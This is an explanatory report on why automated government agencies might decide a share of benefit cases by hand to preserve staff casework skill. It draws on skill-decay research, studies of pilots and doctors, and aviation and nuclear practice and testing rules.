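# Routinely processing a share of government cases by hand to preserve casework skill

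## Why an automated agency would still process some cases by hand

Government agencies increasingly use software to decide benefit claims, tax returns and permit applications, or to prepare the decision for an official. Staff then do less of this work and may eventually lose the ability to do it. One response is to deliberately have staff decide some cases from start to finish without the automated system's output. The percentage of cases decided this way is the *manual share*. It is meant to protect the agency's *fallback*, which is the people, procedures and access it would rely on during an *interruption*, when it has to work without the system. A technical failure, a court order or the discovery that the system has been wrong for months could cause an interruption.

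Casework is harder to picture than flying an aircraft, so it helps to follow one application through an office before asking what automation takes away.

### One application, from intake to notice

Suppose a warehouse worker quits to attend a training course and then claims unemployment insurance, which in the United States supports people who lose a job through no fault of their own. In the claim, the worker tells the state agency how the job ended. The agency notifies the employer, who replies that the worker walked out for no reason. According to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a study of how American states decide benefit claims, when accounts conflict like this, an adjudicator (the official who decides the claim) must go back to one or both sides for more facts. The replies can take weeks.

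Verification overlaps with this fact-finding, as the adjudicator checks the worker's earnings against wage records and asks for proof of enrollment. To apply the rules, the adjudicator determines whether the worker earned enough in the period the law counts, and whether the state accepts this kind of course as a reason to quit. The adjudicator then calculates the weekly payment from past wages.

Much of the work up to this point is mechanical. But suppose the course began a month after the worker left, and the worker had also complained about a change of shifts. The adjudicator can't tell from wage records why the worker quit, so has to weigh two accounts and decide which to believe. The adjudicator then writes a notice that gives the decision, the reasons for it and how to appeal. Writing the notice is part of the skill, because federal auditors who sample these decisions deduct points for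 thin written reasons as well as for weak fact collection and misapplied law. Food assistance cases are handled similarly, but federal rules also require an interview, in which the caseworker goes through the applicant's information and documents on income and residence.

People learn this work slowly. Ho and colleagues report that official training for unemployment adjudicators takes six to eight weeks, but many need far longer to feel competent. They cite a count of 3,600 requirements for assessing eligibility, and an employee of California's agency who was still called "the new guy" after 17 years. When California hired extra staff early in the pandemic, some tasks took two to five times longer because experienced staff had to stop to teach the new hires.

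### What automation leaves for staff

In a fully automated program, the software takes in the form, matches the records, applies the rules, calculates the payment and issues the letter. The remaining staff answer questions, fix reported errors and update the system's rules when the law changes, but they don't decide claims. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has automated some decisions on benefits for the families of veterans whose deaths are connected to their service. In *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), Thomas, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, told Congress that the department's inspector general had found legal or procedural problems in almost all the automated decisions and letters. To spot such problems, staff need to know what a lawful decision looks like, and most people learn that by writing decisions themselves.

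In a second arrangement, the system drafts a decision and a person approves it. Nevada's unemployment agency uses generative AI to gather the data on a claim and recommend an outcome, which a staff member then considers. The state also planned a tool for appeals that would read hearing transcripts and evidence and propose a decision, reportedly cutting the time per case from several hours to five minutes. Nevada officials stress that a human reviews every decision. A former deputy director at the US Department of Labor told a reporter, in remarks that Ho and colleagues quote, that it was "a little bit concerning" to give people recommendations and a box to check while they are under pressure from a backlog. Whether or not these decisions are accurate, staff now practice looking for faults in a finished argument instead of finding the facts and building the reasoning themselves.

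Elsewhere, staff concentrate on the cases, or parts of cases, that the system flags. Georgia's food-assistance tools compare a renewal form with information on file and raise red flags for staff to review. During the pandemic, Wisconsin's unemployment agency worked with Google on a model that scored how likely each application was to merit approval. The agency used it on "holds", claims whose eligibility it could not immediately verify. The model either lifted the hold, which released the benefit, or left the claim for staff. State auditors later reported projected weekly error rates of 5.5% to 26.8% and found that the agency had relied on its initial testing to establish the model's accuracy.

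Flagging claims for human review gives staff more practice than full automation does, but in an office like Wisconsin's they see mostly difficult claims and few ordinary ones. Experienced adjudicators can probably manage with that mix for some years. New recruits are worse off because they no longer get the easy claims on which their predecessors learned.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. In her account, the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left to watch the system and take over when it fails.

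An operator needs skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill declines without practice. Physical control becomes clumsier, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may in effect be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also declines, because people most easily remember what they recall often, and because they build working knowledge of a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Takeovers are also likely to happen in abnormal conditions, so the operator needs more skill than average even though monitoring has left them with less.

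Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if the designers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no obvious standard for judging whether its decisions are wrong.

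The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, and in Bainbridge's phrase the new systems are "riding on their skills". Their successors will not have that experience. An agency that automates this year may see no loss of casework skill for a decade, then lose a great deal of it as staff retire. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on training.

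As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable and told them to provide simulators instead, but warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen.

The points about speed apply poorly to office work, because a reactor may give its operator seconds, whereas a benefit claim can wait while the adjudicator looks up a regulation or asks a colleague. The points about knowledge and generations apply fairly well, since an adjudicator's skill consists largely of knowing which question to ask next. The agency is worse off in one respect. Bainbridge's simple answer is to shut down a plant when stopping it costs little, but a benefits agency cannot stop paying people. When it fails to keep up, claimants wait. In the spring of 2020, when new unemployment claims ran at 11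 to 33 times their earlier level, about a tenth of first-time applicants waited more than 70 days for money. Minnesota's agency estimated that it needed some 4,000 staff and had 1,500. Those delays came from a surge in claims, but an agency that had shed most of its adjudicators after automating would face a similar shortage of staff with an ordinary caseload on the first day of an interruption.

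When automation fails, an agency has to rely on its *reserve*, the unaided skill it already holds. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, restate Bainbridge's worry for AI in these terms and add an economic reason to expect the reserve to shrink. In their model, the better an automated checker works, the less an extra unit of human skill adds while the checker is working, so an organization that minimizes its costs will choose to maintain less skill, even if its managers are careful. The speed of *skill decay*, the loss of a learned ability through lack of use, has to be measured, and most direct measurements come from occupations other than casework.

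### Unaided processing, review and appeal

Officials who defend an automated system often respond to concerns about losing casework skill by saying that humans are still involved. Those humans may be doing any of three quite different jobs.

*Unaided processing* means working a case from the evidence and the rules without seeing what the automated system decided or suggested. In the warehouse worker's case, the adjudicator would open the file with no recommendation in it, decide whom to question, and write the notice.

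Most policy on human oversight concerns review of the system's answers, and its main demand is authority. In *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a Center for Democracy and Technology brief on AI in public benefits, oversight means "actual power to intercede", including the power to suspend the system or end its use. That is a sensible demand, but an official with the authority to switch the system off may have no staff who could handle claims without it. Review also gives staff little practice at deciding cases themselves, because it begins from the system's answer. Gan and Gan point to research on automation bias in which people using an imperfect aid, including experts, missed problems it failed to flag and followed its bad advice. They observe that neither the presence of reviewers on a process diagram nor good results achieved with the tool running establishes that anyone could find the errors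 alone.

An appeal starts later still, when someone affected contests the decision. A different official hears it, such as an administrative law judge in American unemployment insurance. Appeals do exercise fact-finding and judgment, sometimes at a high level, but it is the judge who gets the practice. The cases are also unrepresentative, because people who receive money by mistake seldom complain. An appeals body may have automated help too, as Nevada's plans show.

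Some Australian statutes let an official replace a decision made by an automated system. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's legislation, tells departments to work out whether the replacement decision is itself open to merits review, in which a new decision-maker reconsiders the case. An agency could offer both safeguards and still have nobody who regularly decides cases from the beginning.

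### The practices, and who has proposed them

Four practices could supply the missing work:

- A manual share sends a set percentage of live cases to staff, who decide them unaided.
- *Quality-control review*, a fresh check of a sampled case to estimate how often an agency's decisions are wrong, could double as practice if the reviewer works the case before seeing the original answer.
- *Rotation* moves staff for set periods between supervising automated work and processing cases themselves.
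- A *drill* is a planned exercise in which staff work for a limited time as if the system were down.

Few people have explicitly proposed any of these for government. The nearest proposal comes from American administrative law, where scholars have argued since 2020 that an agency adopting an AI tool should have staff handle a random set of cases without it, mainly to measure the tool's accuracy and bias. They cite preserving staff expertise as a further benefit. They also concede that working alongside a tool may influence how people judge cases, and suggest including staff whose experience predates it. That remedy works only until those staff retire, which is again Bainbridge's point about generations.

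Official guidance tends to specify that staff should be able to decide cases manually, but not how they should maintain that skill. The Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) tells agencies to plan for failure so that an "appropriately trained officer can make a decision manually" and explain it to the applicant. The guide calls for general continuing training, but this passage does not specify how much practice the officer needs to stay trained. Gan and Gan, who write about organizations in general, would accept "simulations, independent diagnosis, or designed exercises" in place of routine work if tests show that people learn from them.

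No known agency keeps a manual share expressly to preserve skill. Germany's tax offices have officials examine some randomly selected returns, but they do so to check the automated process. What follows therefore calls for caution, because the direct evidence has to come from other professions and from programs with other aims. Agencies may not keep a manual share for this purpose simply because unaided work takes staff time that they are short of.

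### Staffing in late 2026

*Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. Rojas was talking about AI agents and computer networks, and wanted the agents to run with minimal privileges under continuous monitoring. He was not setting policy for food-assistance casework, which state employees carry out. His remark is still relevant to the manual share, because an agency that cannot spare people to check a system's output will find it even harder to spare them to process cases by hand.

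*AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) describes a July House hearing where the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) defended its tools and Democrats objected to falling numbers of claims staff. According to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, Representative Nikki Budzinski said the VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, with 600,000 claims pending, and that faulty output had left examiners feeling like unpaid software testers. Officials had told lawmakers earlier in the year that wider use of AI had not increased errors, but Democrats disputed this (Government Executive, *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing, but Dems worry about errors*, 2026). By November, employees were telling Hogan that mistakes by an automated tool could delay or deny benefits (*As the VA leans on automation,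 errors in veterans' claims soar*, 2026).

In reply, Robert Orifici, the department's acting deputy chief information officer, testified at the July hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim. According to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*, the tools search a veteran's evidence folder and fill in memos on toxic exposure. Even if Orifici's statement is accurate, those employees may not be able to find the evidence and write the memo themselves.

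## Finding out which casework skills fade without practice

Whether an agency's employees could still put a claim together by hand depends on which parts of the work they forget and how quickly. The agency needs at least a rough answer before it decides what to practice, because it can't spare the staff to practice everything. For over a century, psychologists have studied how people forget trained skills, mostly in laboratories and the armed forces, and more recently in medicine.

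### How quickly trained skills fade

The usual starting point is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles. In these studies, people learned a task, went without it for a known period and then took a test. Tatel (2023) summarizes the findings in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. The losses are in standard deviations, so someone in the middle of a newly trained group who loses one standard deviation drops to about the group's 16th percentile.

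People lost almost nothing within a day, but after more than a year without use they had lost about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations (Tatel gives both figures). In between, the average loss was 1.0 after one to seven days, only 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.4 after three to six months. People do not forget more in a week than in two months, so the studies of short gaps presumably used different tasks from the studies of longer ones. About half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and 2% from gaps of more than a year. The finding that longer gaps bring larger losses is therefore more reliable than any particular figure for a year.

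People lost more skill on mental tasks such as problem-solving and decision-making (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and their accuracy fell far more (1.02) than their speed (0.33). Deciding a benefit claim is mental work that depends mainly on accuracy, so both comparisons suggest that casework skill is especially prone to fading.

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of job-related training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38. Losses were largest on tasks with moderate mental demands and almost no physical ones, like much desk work, and only modest on complex tasks. An adjudicator may therefore retain the judgment needed for a disputed resignation better than the steps of a benefit calculation, even though the judgment is harder to learn.

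Tatel's own analysis is much larger, with 457 sources, but covers only skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy on these skills fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month of little or no use. According to the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lost half of their accuracy gains from training after about 6.5 months and half of their speed gains after about 13 months. An agency should not apply those periods to adjudicators, because their work has almost no physical component.

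Tatel found that when people had a few chances to perform the task during the gap, their monthly loss of accuracy was 0.06 standard deviations smaller, a reduction equal to most of the average monthly loss. This is probably the best general support for the idea that handling a small share of cases by hand could preserve a good deal of skill. However, the finding rests on a tenth of the accuracy results, and there was no such benefit for speed.

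Many of these studies tested people soon after they had learned a task for the first time. An adjudicator with fifteen years of experience may forget more slowly, but the evidence is mixed. A meta-analysis that Tatel cites found that practice beyond mastery moderately improved retention. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of this, although 87% of the studies they pooled lacked the information needed to check.

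### Pilots who watch the automation fly

In most of these experiments, people stopped or nearly stopped doing the task, but staff in an automated office often watch the system do the work and might keep their skills by following along. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied this possibility in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with computers that handle navigation. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and recorded errors large enough to matter in actual flight.

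The pilots could still control the aircraft well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the steering guidance display turned off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they went off course on only one of 48 assignments. They did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Without the navigation computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and only one completed the exercise without a navigation error.

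Almost all the pilots could still operate the older navigation equipment. Their more serious errors came from failing to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart but did not descend to it. The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed a problem, but when an altimeter or heading indicator failed, about a third did not check it against the other instruments. An adjudicator with the same weakness would know how to look up the rule on quitting a job, and might notice that the dates in the file conflict, but would not think to call the employer.

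Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the results show which skills were weak but not how much each pilot had lost. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up but their mental skills deteriorated, which matches the pattern Casner and colleagues found.

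Attentive supervision may also help. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the simulator session made more navigation errors. This is only a correlation among 16 volunteers, and Bainbridge's doubts about sustained monitoring apply to office staff too.

Physical skill can fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the approach path less precisely than short-haul pilots. This is compatible with Casner and colleagues' findings, because a precision score can reflect deviations too small to be operational errors.

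Haslbeck and Hoermann also found that recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Pilots do not join long-haul fleets at random, so other differences may have contributed. Still, the result is a reason not to use seniority as a measure of readiness. An official with 20 years of service who has spent the last eight supervising the automated system may be less ready to decide a claim than a junior colleague who decided one last week.

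### Doctors after AI arrives

The closest measurements involving AI itself come from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which software can highlight possible growths for the doctor. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 examinations that 19 doctors performed without the software, some before their clinics adopted it and some after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

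That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study was observational. The researchers compared two periods without assigning some doctors to use AI and others to go without it. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. If the doctors did change, they may have lost some of their ability to spot adenomas or become used to looking less hard. An agency would need a different remedy for each. Regular unaided practice could rebuild a lost ability, whereas staff who have only become less careful might recover within days of learning that the system is down. Sánchez classes before-and-after results of this kind as signals that need further testing.

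A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. When they worked without it again, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were not significantly different from those before AI.

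The trial weakens the case that AI quickly damages skill, but it can't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. The trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, and in an earlier randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, much of the software's benefit came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors had also used AI for a limited period, whereas an agency's staff might use an automated system for ten years.

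### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The experienced pilots and doctors in these studies had first learned to work unaided, which a recruit who joins an automated office may never do. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes *deskilling*, the decay of a skill, from *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire it, and *mis-skilling*, in which someone learns a flawed version of the skill and mistakes it for the real one. The paper mentions a trainee doctor whose AI-generated note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. A new adjudicator who signs an AI-drafted notice could be in the same position, and a supervisor who read only the notice could not tell.

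Experiments on learning suggest that the form of assistance matters a lot. In one cited by Gan and Gan, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. AI help affected what people learned, and the effect depended on how they used it. The experiment covered learning a new skill, so an agency can't use it to estimate how fast its staff will lose skills they already have.

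Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of assistance in *Proximal State Nudging*, a study of 60 people learning to race or park in a driving simulator. The standard kind blended the computer's steering with the learner's. The other guided learners toward situations where help made the most difference to their results, then reduced the help so that they could see the effect of their own actions. Learners' unaided driving improved up to seven times as much with the second kind as with the first. One explanation is that learners with standard assistance credit themselves with the computer's corrections. Similarly, a trainee who reads the system's recommendation before forming an opinion could find it hard to tell afterward whether they would have reached the same conclusion alone.

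Early use of AI may not always stunt a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI did better in their later examinations than those who learned conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so its findings are not conclusive.

Experienced staff who have become rusty need different help from new recruits because they are recovering a skill they once had. Tatel describes researchers in the early 1900s who taught themselves typing or juggling, stopped for months or years, and then relearned faster than they had first learned. Recruits have no earlier skill to draw on, so giving them a few unaided claims a month may achieve little unless an experienced colleague teaches them the work and explains what went wrong.

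### What studies of caseworkers show

The direct evidence on caseworkers concerns how they respond to a tool, and some of it is encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline receive a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural test and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. Many of the errors were mild, so staff were not just rejecting absurd scores.

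Workers in Douglas County, Colorado, were similarly independent. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analyzed transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports of maltreatment, some with a new risk score and some without. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores, largely ignored those in the middle, and explained disagreements by pointing to context the algorithm lacked. They changed their decision because of a high score in only two cases.

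These findings show that caseworkers can resist a faulty or uninformative tool while they still do the underlying work. In both counties, staff had the details of the report and had to reach their own decision, with the score as extra information. This gave them much more practice than an official gets from approving a finished draft. The Colorado transcripts also date from soon after the tool was introduced, when staff had had little time to lose skill.

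Neither study tested what staff could do unaided after years of automation. Eiermann and colleagues call research on how officials interact with such tools "relatively sparse" and note that most of it concerns police and courts. Evidence on long-term skill loss in public administration is even scarcer. An agency can't look up how fast benefit adjudicators forget their work, so it has to start with estimates from other occupations and correct them by testing its own staff.

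### Ranking the tasks in a claims office

The agency first needs to divide casework into tasks small enough for one person to perform and another to mark. "Adjudication" is too broad, because someone may remember the eligibility rules but have forgotten how to question an employer. The agency can then set aside tasks that staff still perform every day, such as explaining a decision over the phone. For each remaining task, it needs to estimate how fast the skill fades, how long staff take to relearn it, and how much harm doing it badly would cause.

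As a first guess from the research, skill at mental work that depends on accuracy probably fades faster than skill at routine computer operation. These studies do not account for changes in the law. An adjudicator may perfectly remember a rule that the legislature repealed two years ago. Tasks that depend on frequently amended rules therefore deserve a higher rating, even if people remember them well.

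Training records can help the agency estimate how long a skill takes to relearn, particularly if they show how long new or returning staff took to reach a normal error rate. The length of the official course is a poor substitute, since many adjudicators take far longer to feel competent. To judge how much harm a mistake would do, the agency would ask whether it delays a payment or wrongly denies one, and whether anyone is likely to notice. An underpayment that the agency can correct next month is less serious than a denial that the claimant never appeals.

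Relearning time can matter as much as the initial loss of skill. Suppose that when an interruption begins, staff get an extra 20% of decisions wrong from lack of practice, and that this excess falls steadily to zero over *T* weeks. If they handle *N* cases a week, they will make about ½ × 0.20 × *N* × *T* extra wrong decisions. At 500 cases a week, a skill that takes two weeks to recover leads to 100 extra errors, while one that takes 20 weeks leads to 1,000, even though staff were equally rusty on the first day.

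A simple way to combine the estimates is to score each from 1 to 3 and multiply the scores. Speed of decay scores 3 if staff would be noticeably worse within six months, 2 if within a year, and 1 if only later. Relearning scores 1 if it takes days, 2 if it takes weeks, and 3 if it takes months. Harm scores 1 for an inconvenience to the office, 2 for a delay or wrong amount that the office can put right, and 3 if the claimant wrongly loses a benefit or is left with a debt they can't afford. The table applies this method to the warehouse worker's claim from the previous section. The scores are illustrative guesses for an office that has automated every task listed.

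| Task | Decay | Relearning | Harm | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Noticing what is missing or contradictory in the file | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Deciding whether to believe the worker or the employer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Applying the state's rules on reasons for quitting | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Questioning both sides to get the facts | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Writing a notice that explains the decision | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
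| Calculating the weekly payment | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Entering the claim and checking wage records | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Payment calculation ranks low even though staff may forget it quickly, because they could relearn it in a few days with worked examples and a current guide. Noticing a gap in the file ranks first partly because the pilots who saw that an instrument was wrong did not check the others. The second row is the least certain, since people seem to retain complex tasks relatively well. If the agency lowered its decay score from 2 to 1, the total would fall to 9, which is still above notice-writing and payment calculation. An agency should try changes like this before relying on the ranking, and replace its guesses with test results as they come in.

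Recruits need a separate ranking because they can't forget skills they haven't learned. For them, the agency can drop the decay score and use the relearning scores for learning time, though these would probably need to be higher. With the table's current scores, noticing gaps and weighing conflicting accounts would tie for first, and both arise mostly in disputed claims. If staff processed only the simplest claims by hand, recruits would have a sensible place to start, but experienced adjudicators would be practicing the skills they could most easily recover.

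## Choosing the rule: encouragement, a practice minimum or a test

Once an agency has ranked its tasks, it has to get staff to practice the ones near the top. Staff with a backlog are unlikely to do this on their own, because a claim usually takes longer without the system. Faced with a similar problem, aviation and nuclear regulators have encouraged people to practice, barred them from duty unless they have recently done a set amount of the work (a *practice minimum*), and tested them.

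### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, began with encouragement. Its 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, reported that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand. The alert asked airlines to give pilots chances to practice when the workload was low and to make clear when pilots should leave the automation on.

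A second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and perhaps an entire flight. It also recommends that pilots practice with different parts of the automation switched off. The captain decides each time whether conditions are suitable. Bad weather, high terrain, heavy traffic, fatigue, an inexperienced crew or a fault in the aircraft count against flying by hand. The FAA advises airlines not to replace this judgment with blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night.

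The same alert tells airlines to avoid "quotas for manual flying, unless based on scientific evidence", and gives ten hours a month as an example of a quota. This advice came from ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training. The committee's working group wanted pilots to practice more, but wrote in *Recommendation 16-9* that it knew of no evidence for any specific target and that the question should be reopened if evidence appeared. The FAA repeated the warning in *Flightpath Management* (2022), a longer guide that is not legally binding, and this time asked for "validated" scientific evidence. The guide also asks airlines to explain how pilots should regain their skill after an absence. The FAA lists the guide as active.

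European regulators are more cautious about practicing on ordinary flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised its non-binding advice in June 2025. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) notes that the American guide allows extensive hand-flying in normal operations, and advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots may do it. It also advises them to write the conditions into their operating manuals and use flight data to check whether practice is making flights less precise. Some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain altitude.

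The main attraction of encouragement is flexibility. A captain can put off practice on a stormy night, and a claims supervisor could do the same during a surge in unemployment. Encouragement also lets a regulator act before anyone knows how much practice people need.

### What the auditors found

Three years after the first alert, the US Transportation Department's Inspector General published an audit of the FAA's oversight of cockpit automation. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA was "not well positioned" to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this estimate. Only two of the nine randomly selected airlines the auditors visited analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

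Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying under normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. As written, this rule resembled the FAA's advice to practice when the workload was low, but the airline's senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Opportunities to practice were also shrinking. The FAA had introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on automated navigation, and the auditors expected use of these procedures to grow. The same could happen in a benefits office. If it automates simple claims this year and disputed ones next year, caseworkers told to practice "when possible" will practice less each year, without anyone deciding that they should.

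The auditors asked the FAA to develop standards for judging whether pilots got enough training opportunities to maintain their manual skills. The FAA agreed, but pointed to a 2013 regulation that already required airlines to add certain hand-flown maneuvers to simulator training by 2019. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew those maneuvers would be enough. The 2017 alert and the 2022 guide gave airlines fuller advice but did not require them to measure how much their pilots flew by hand.

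More recent figures suggest that pilots still fly by hand very little. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, cites data from three large airlines where manual flight averaged less than five minutes per flight. Regulators can't tell whether the FAA's alerts encouraging manual flying had any effect, because three airlines are a small sample and there is no comparable figure from before 2013.

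The safety group also identified a reason for pilots to ignore the encouragement. Airlines routinely monitor flight data for deviations, and some pilots fear punishment if they fly less precisely by hand. The group recommended that airlines accept more variation from pilots who are practicing. Adjudicators could have a similar worry if managers judge them by how many claims they close each week. Practice is easier to measure in an office, because the case-management system can record which claims staff decided without a recommendation.

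### Minimums for pilots and reactor operators

Although the FAA discourages quotas for hand-flying, it enforces a practice minimum for takeoffs and landings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule requires an airline pilot to have made, within the past 90 days, at least three takeoffs and landings in the type of airplane they will fly. A pilot who falls short must make three more, supervised by a check pilot, an experienced pilot authorized to assess others. These must include a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing on instruments under the most demanding limits the airline is authorized to use. The check pilot can ask for further maneuvers before certifying the pilot as proficient.

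The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires operators of nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, which is 56 or 60 hours, or about 11% of a full-time job. An operator who misses the minimum must complete 40 hours under the direction of a qualified operator before resuming the role, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. For reactors that do not produce power, such as those used in research, the minimum is four hours a quarter, and an operator who misses it must complete six supervised hours to return.

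Unlike encouragement, a practice minimum bars people who fall short from doing the job until they catch up, and an auditor can check it from a duty roster. This gives a manager who is short of time a reason to schedule practice instead of postponing it.

A practice minimum counts activity but does not measure skill. Three takeoffs and landings give a pilot little practice at working out a route without the navigation computer, a task on which Casner and colleagues found serious errors. A quiet shift at a reactor counts as much as a difficult one. The numbers are also hard to justify, since neither regulation gives a reason why three landings or seven shifts are enough.

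Pilots may meet their minimum entirely in a simulator. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international flights have long done this routinely, and many domestic pilots had to do it during the pandemic. The simulator gave them some practice, but a roster showing that every pilot was qualified would not have shown how little some had flown.

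The FAA can consistently require landings while only encouraging hand-flying. The landing rule determines who may fly passengers, and a pilot can satisfy it without any on board. A monthly quota for hand-flying would apply to ordinary flights, and a pilot who was behind at the end of the month might practice in poor weather to meet it. The alerts do not give this reason, but it fits their emphasis on the captain's judgment. The reason is weaker in a benefits office, where practicing at a bad time would normally mean a late decision, and staff could postpone an urgent claim. The lack of evidence for any particular number is just as serious a problem there.

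### Testing reactor operators every year

Nuclear regulators require tests as well as shifts. Under the same Code of Federal Regulations subpart, every operator must pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test, in which they show they can carry out a broad sample of the job's tasks. The plant usually gives the test, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can give its own.

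The standard program also requires operators to practice starting up and shutting down the reactor every year, along with handling emergencies such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. Every two years they practice other events, including the failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can do much of this in a simulator that closely reproduces their own plant. The NRC may approve a different program if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of its training needs.

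The plant uses test results to decide where operators need retraining, and it puts those who perform poorly through an accelerated program. It also has to keep the examination papers and the operators' answers until their licenses are due for renewal, so an inspector can see how well the operators did as well as whether they attended.

A test can cover events that almost never arise in normal work, and it can show whether people get enough practice. People's own accounts of how much they practice are a poor substitute for a test. The Inspector General's auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On average, the group still scored below FAA standards when flying with only basic instruments.

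However, people can pass a test without having the skill it is meant to measure. In the 2022 guide, the FAA warns that many required hand-flying exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not show a pilot's ability, and recommends adding unexpected scenarios. A pilot who examines others on the FAA's behalf told the DOT Office of Inspector General that most pilots being evaluated "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the risk of a mistake. An annual test also shows little about what someone can do eleven months later, so if skill at a task fades within six months, staff will need practice between tests.

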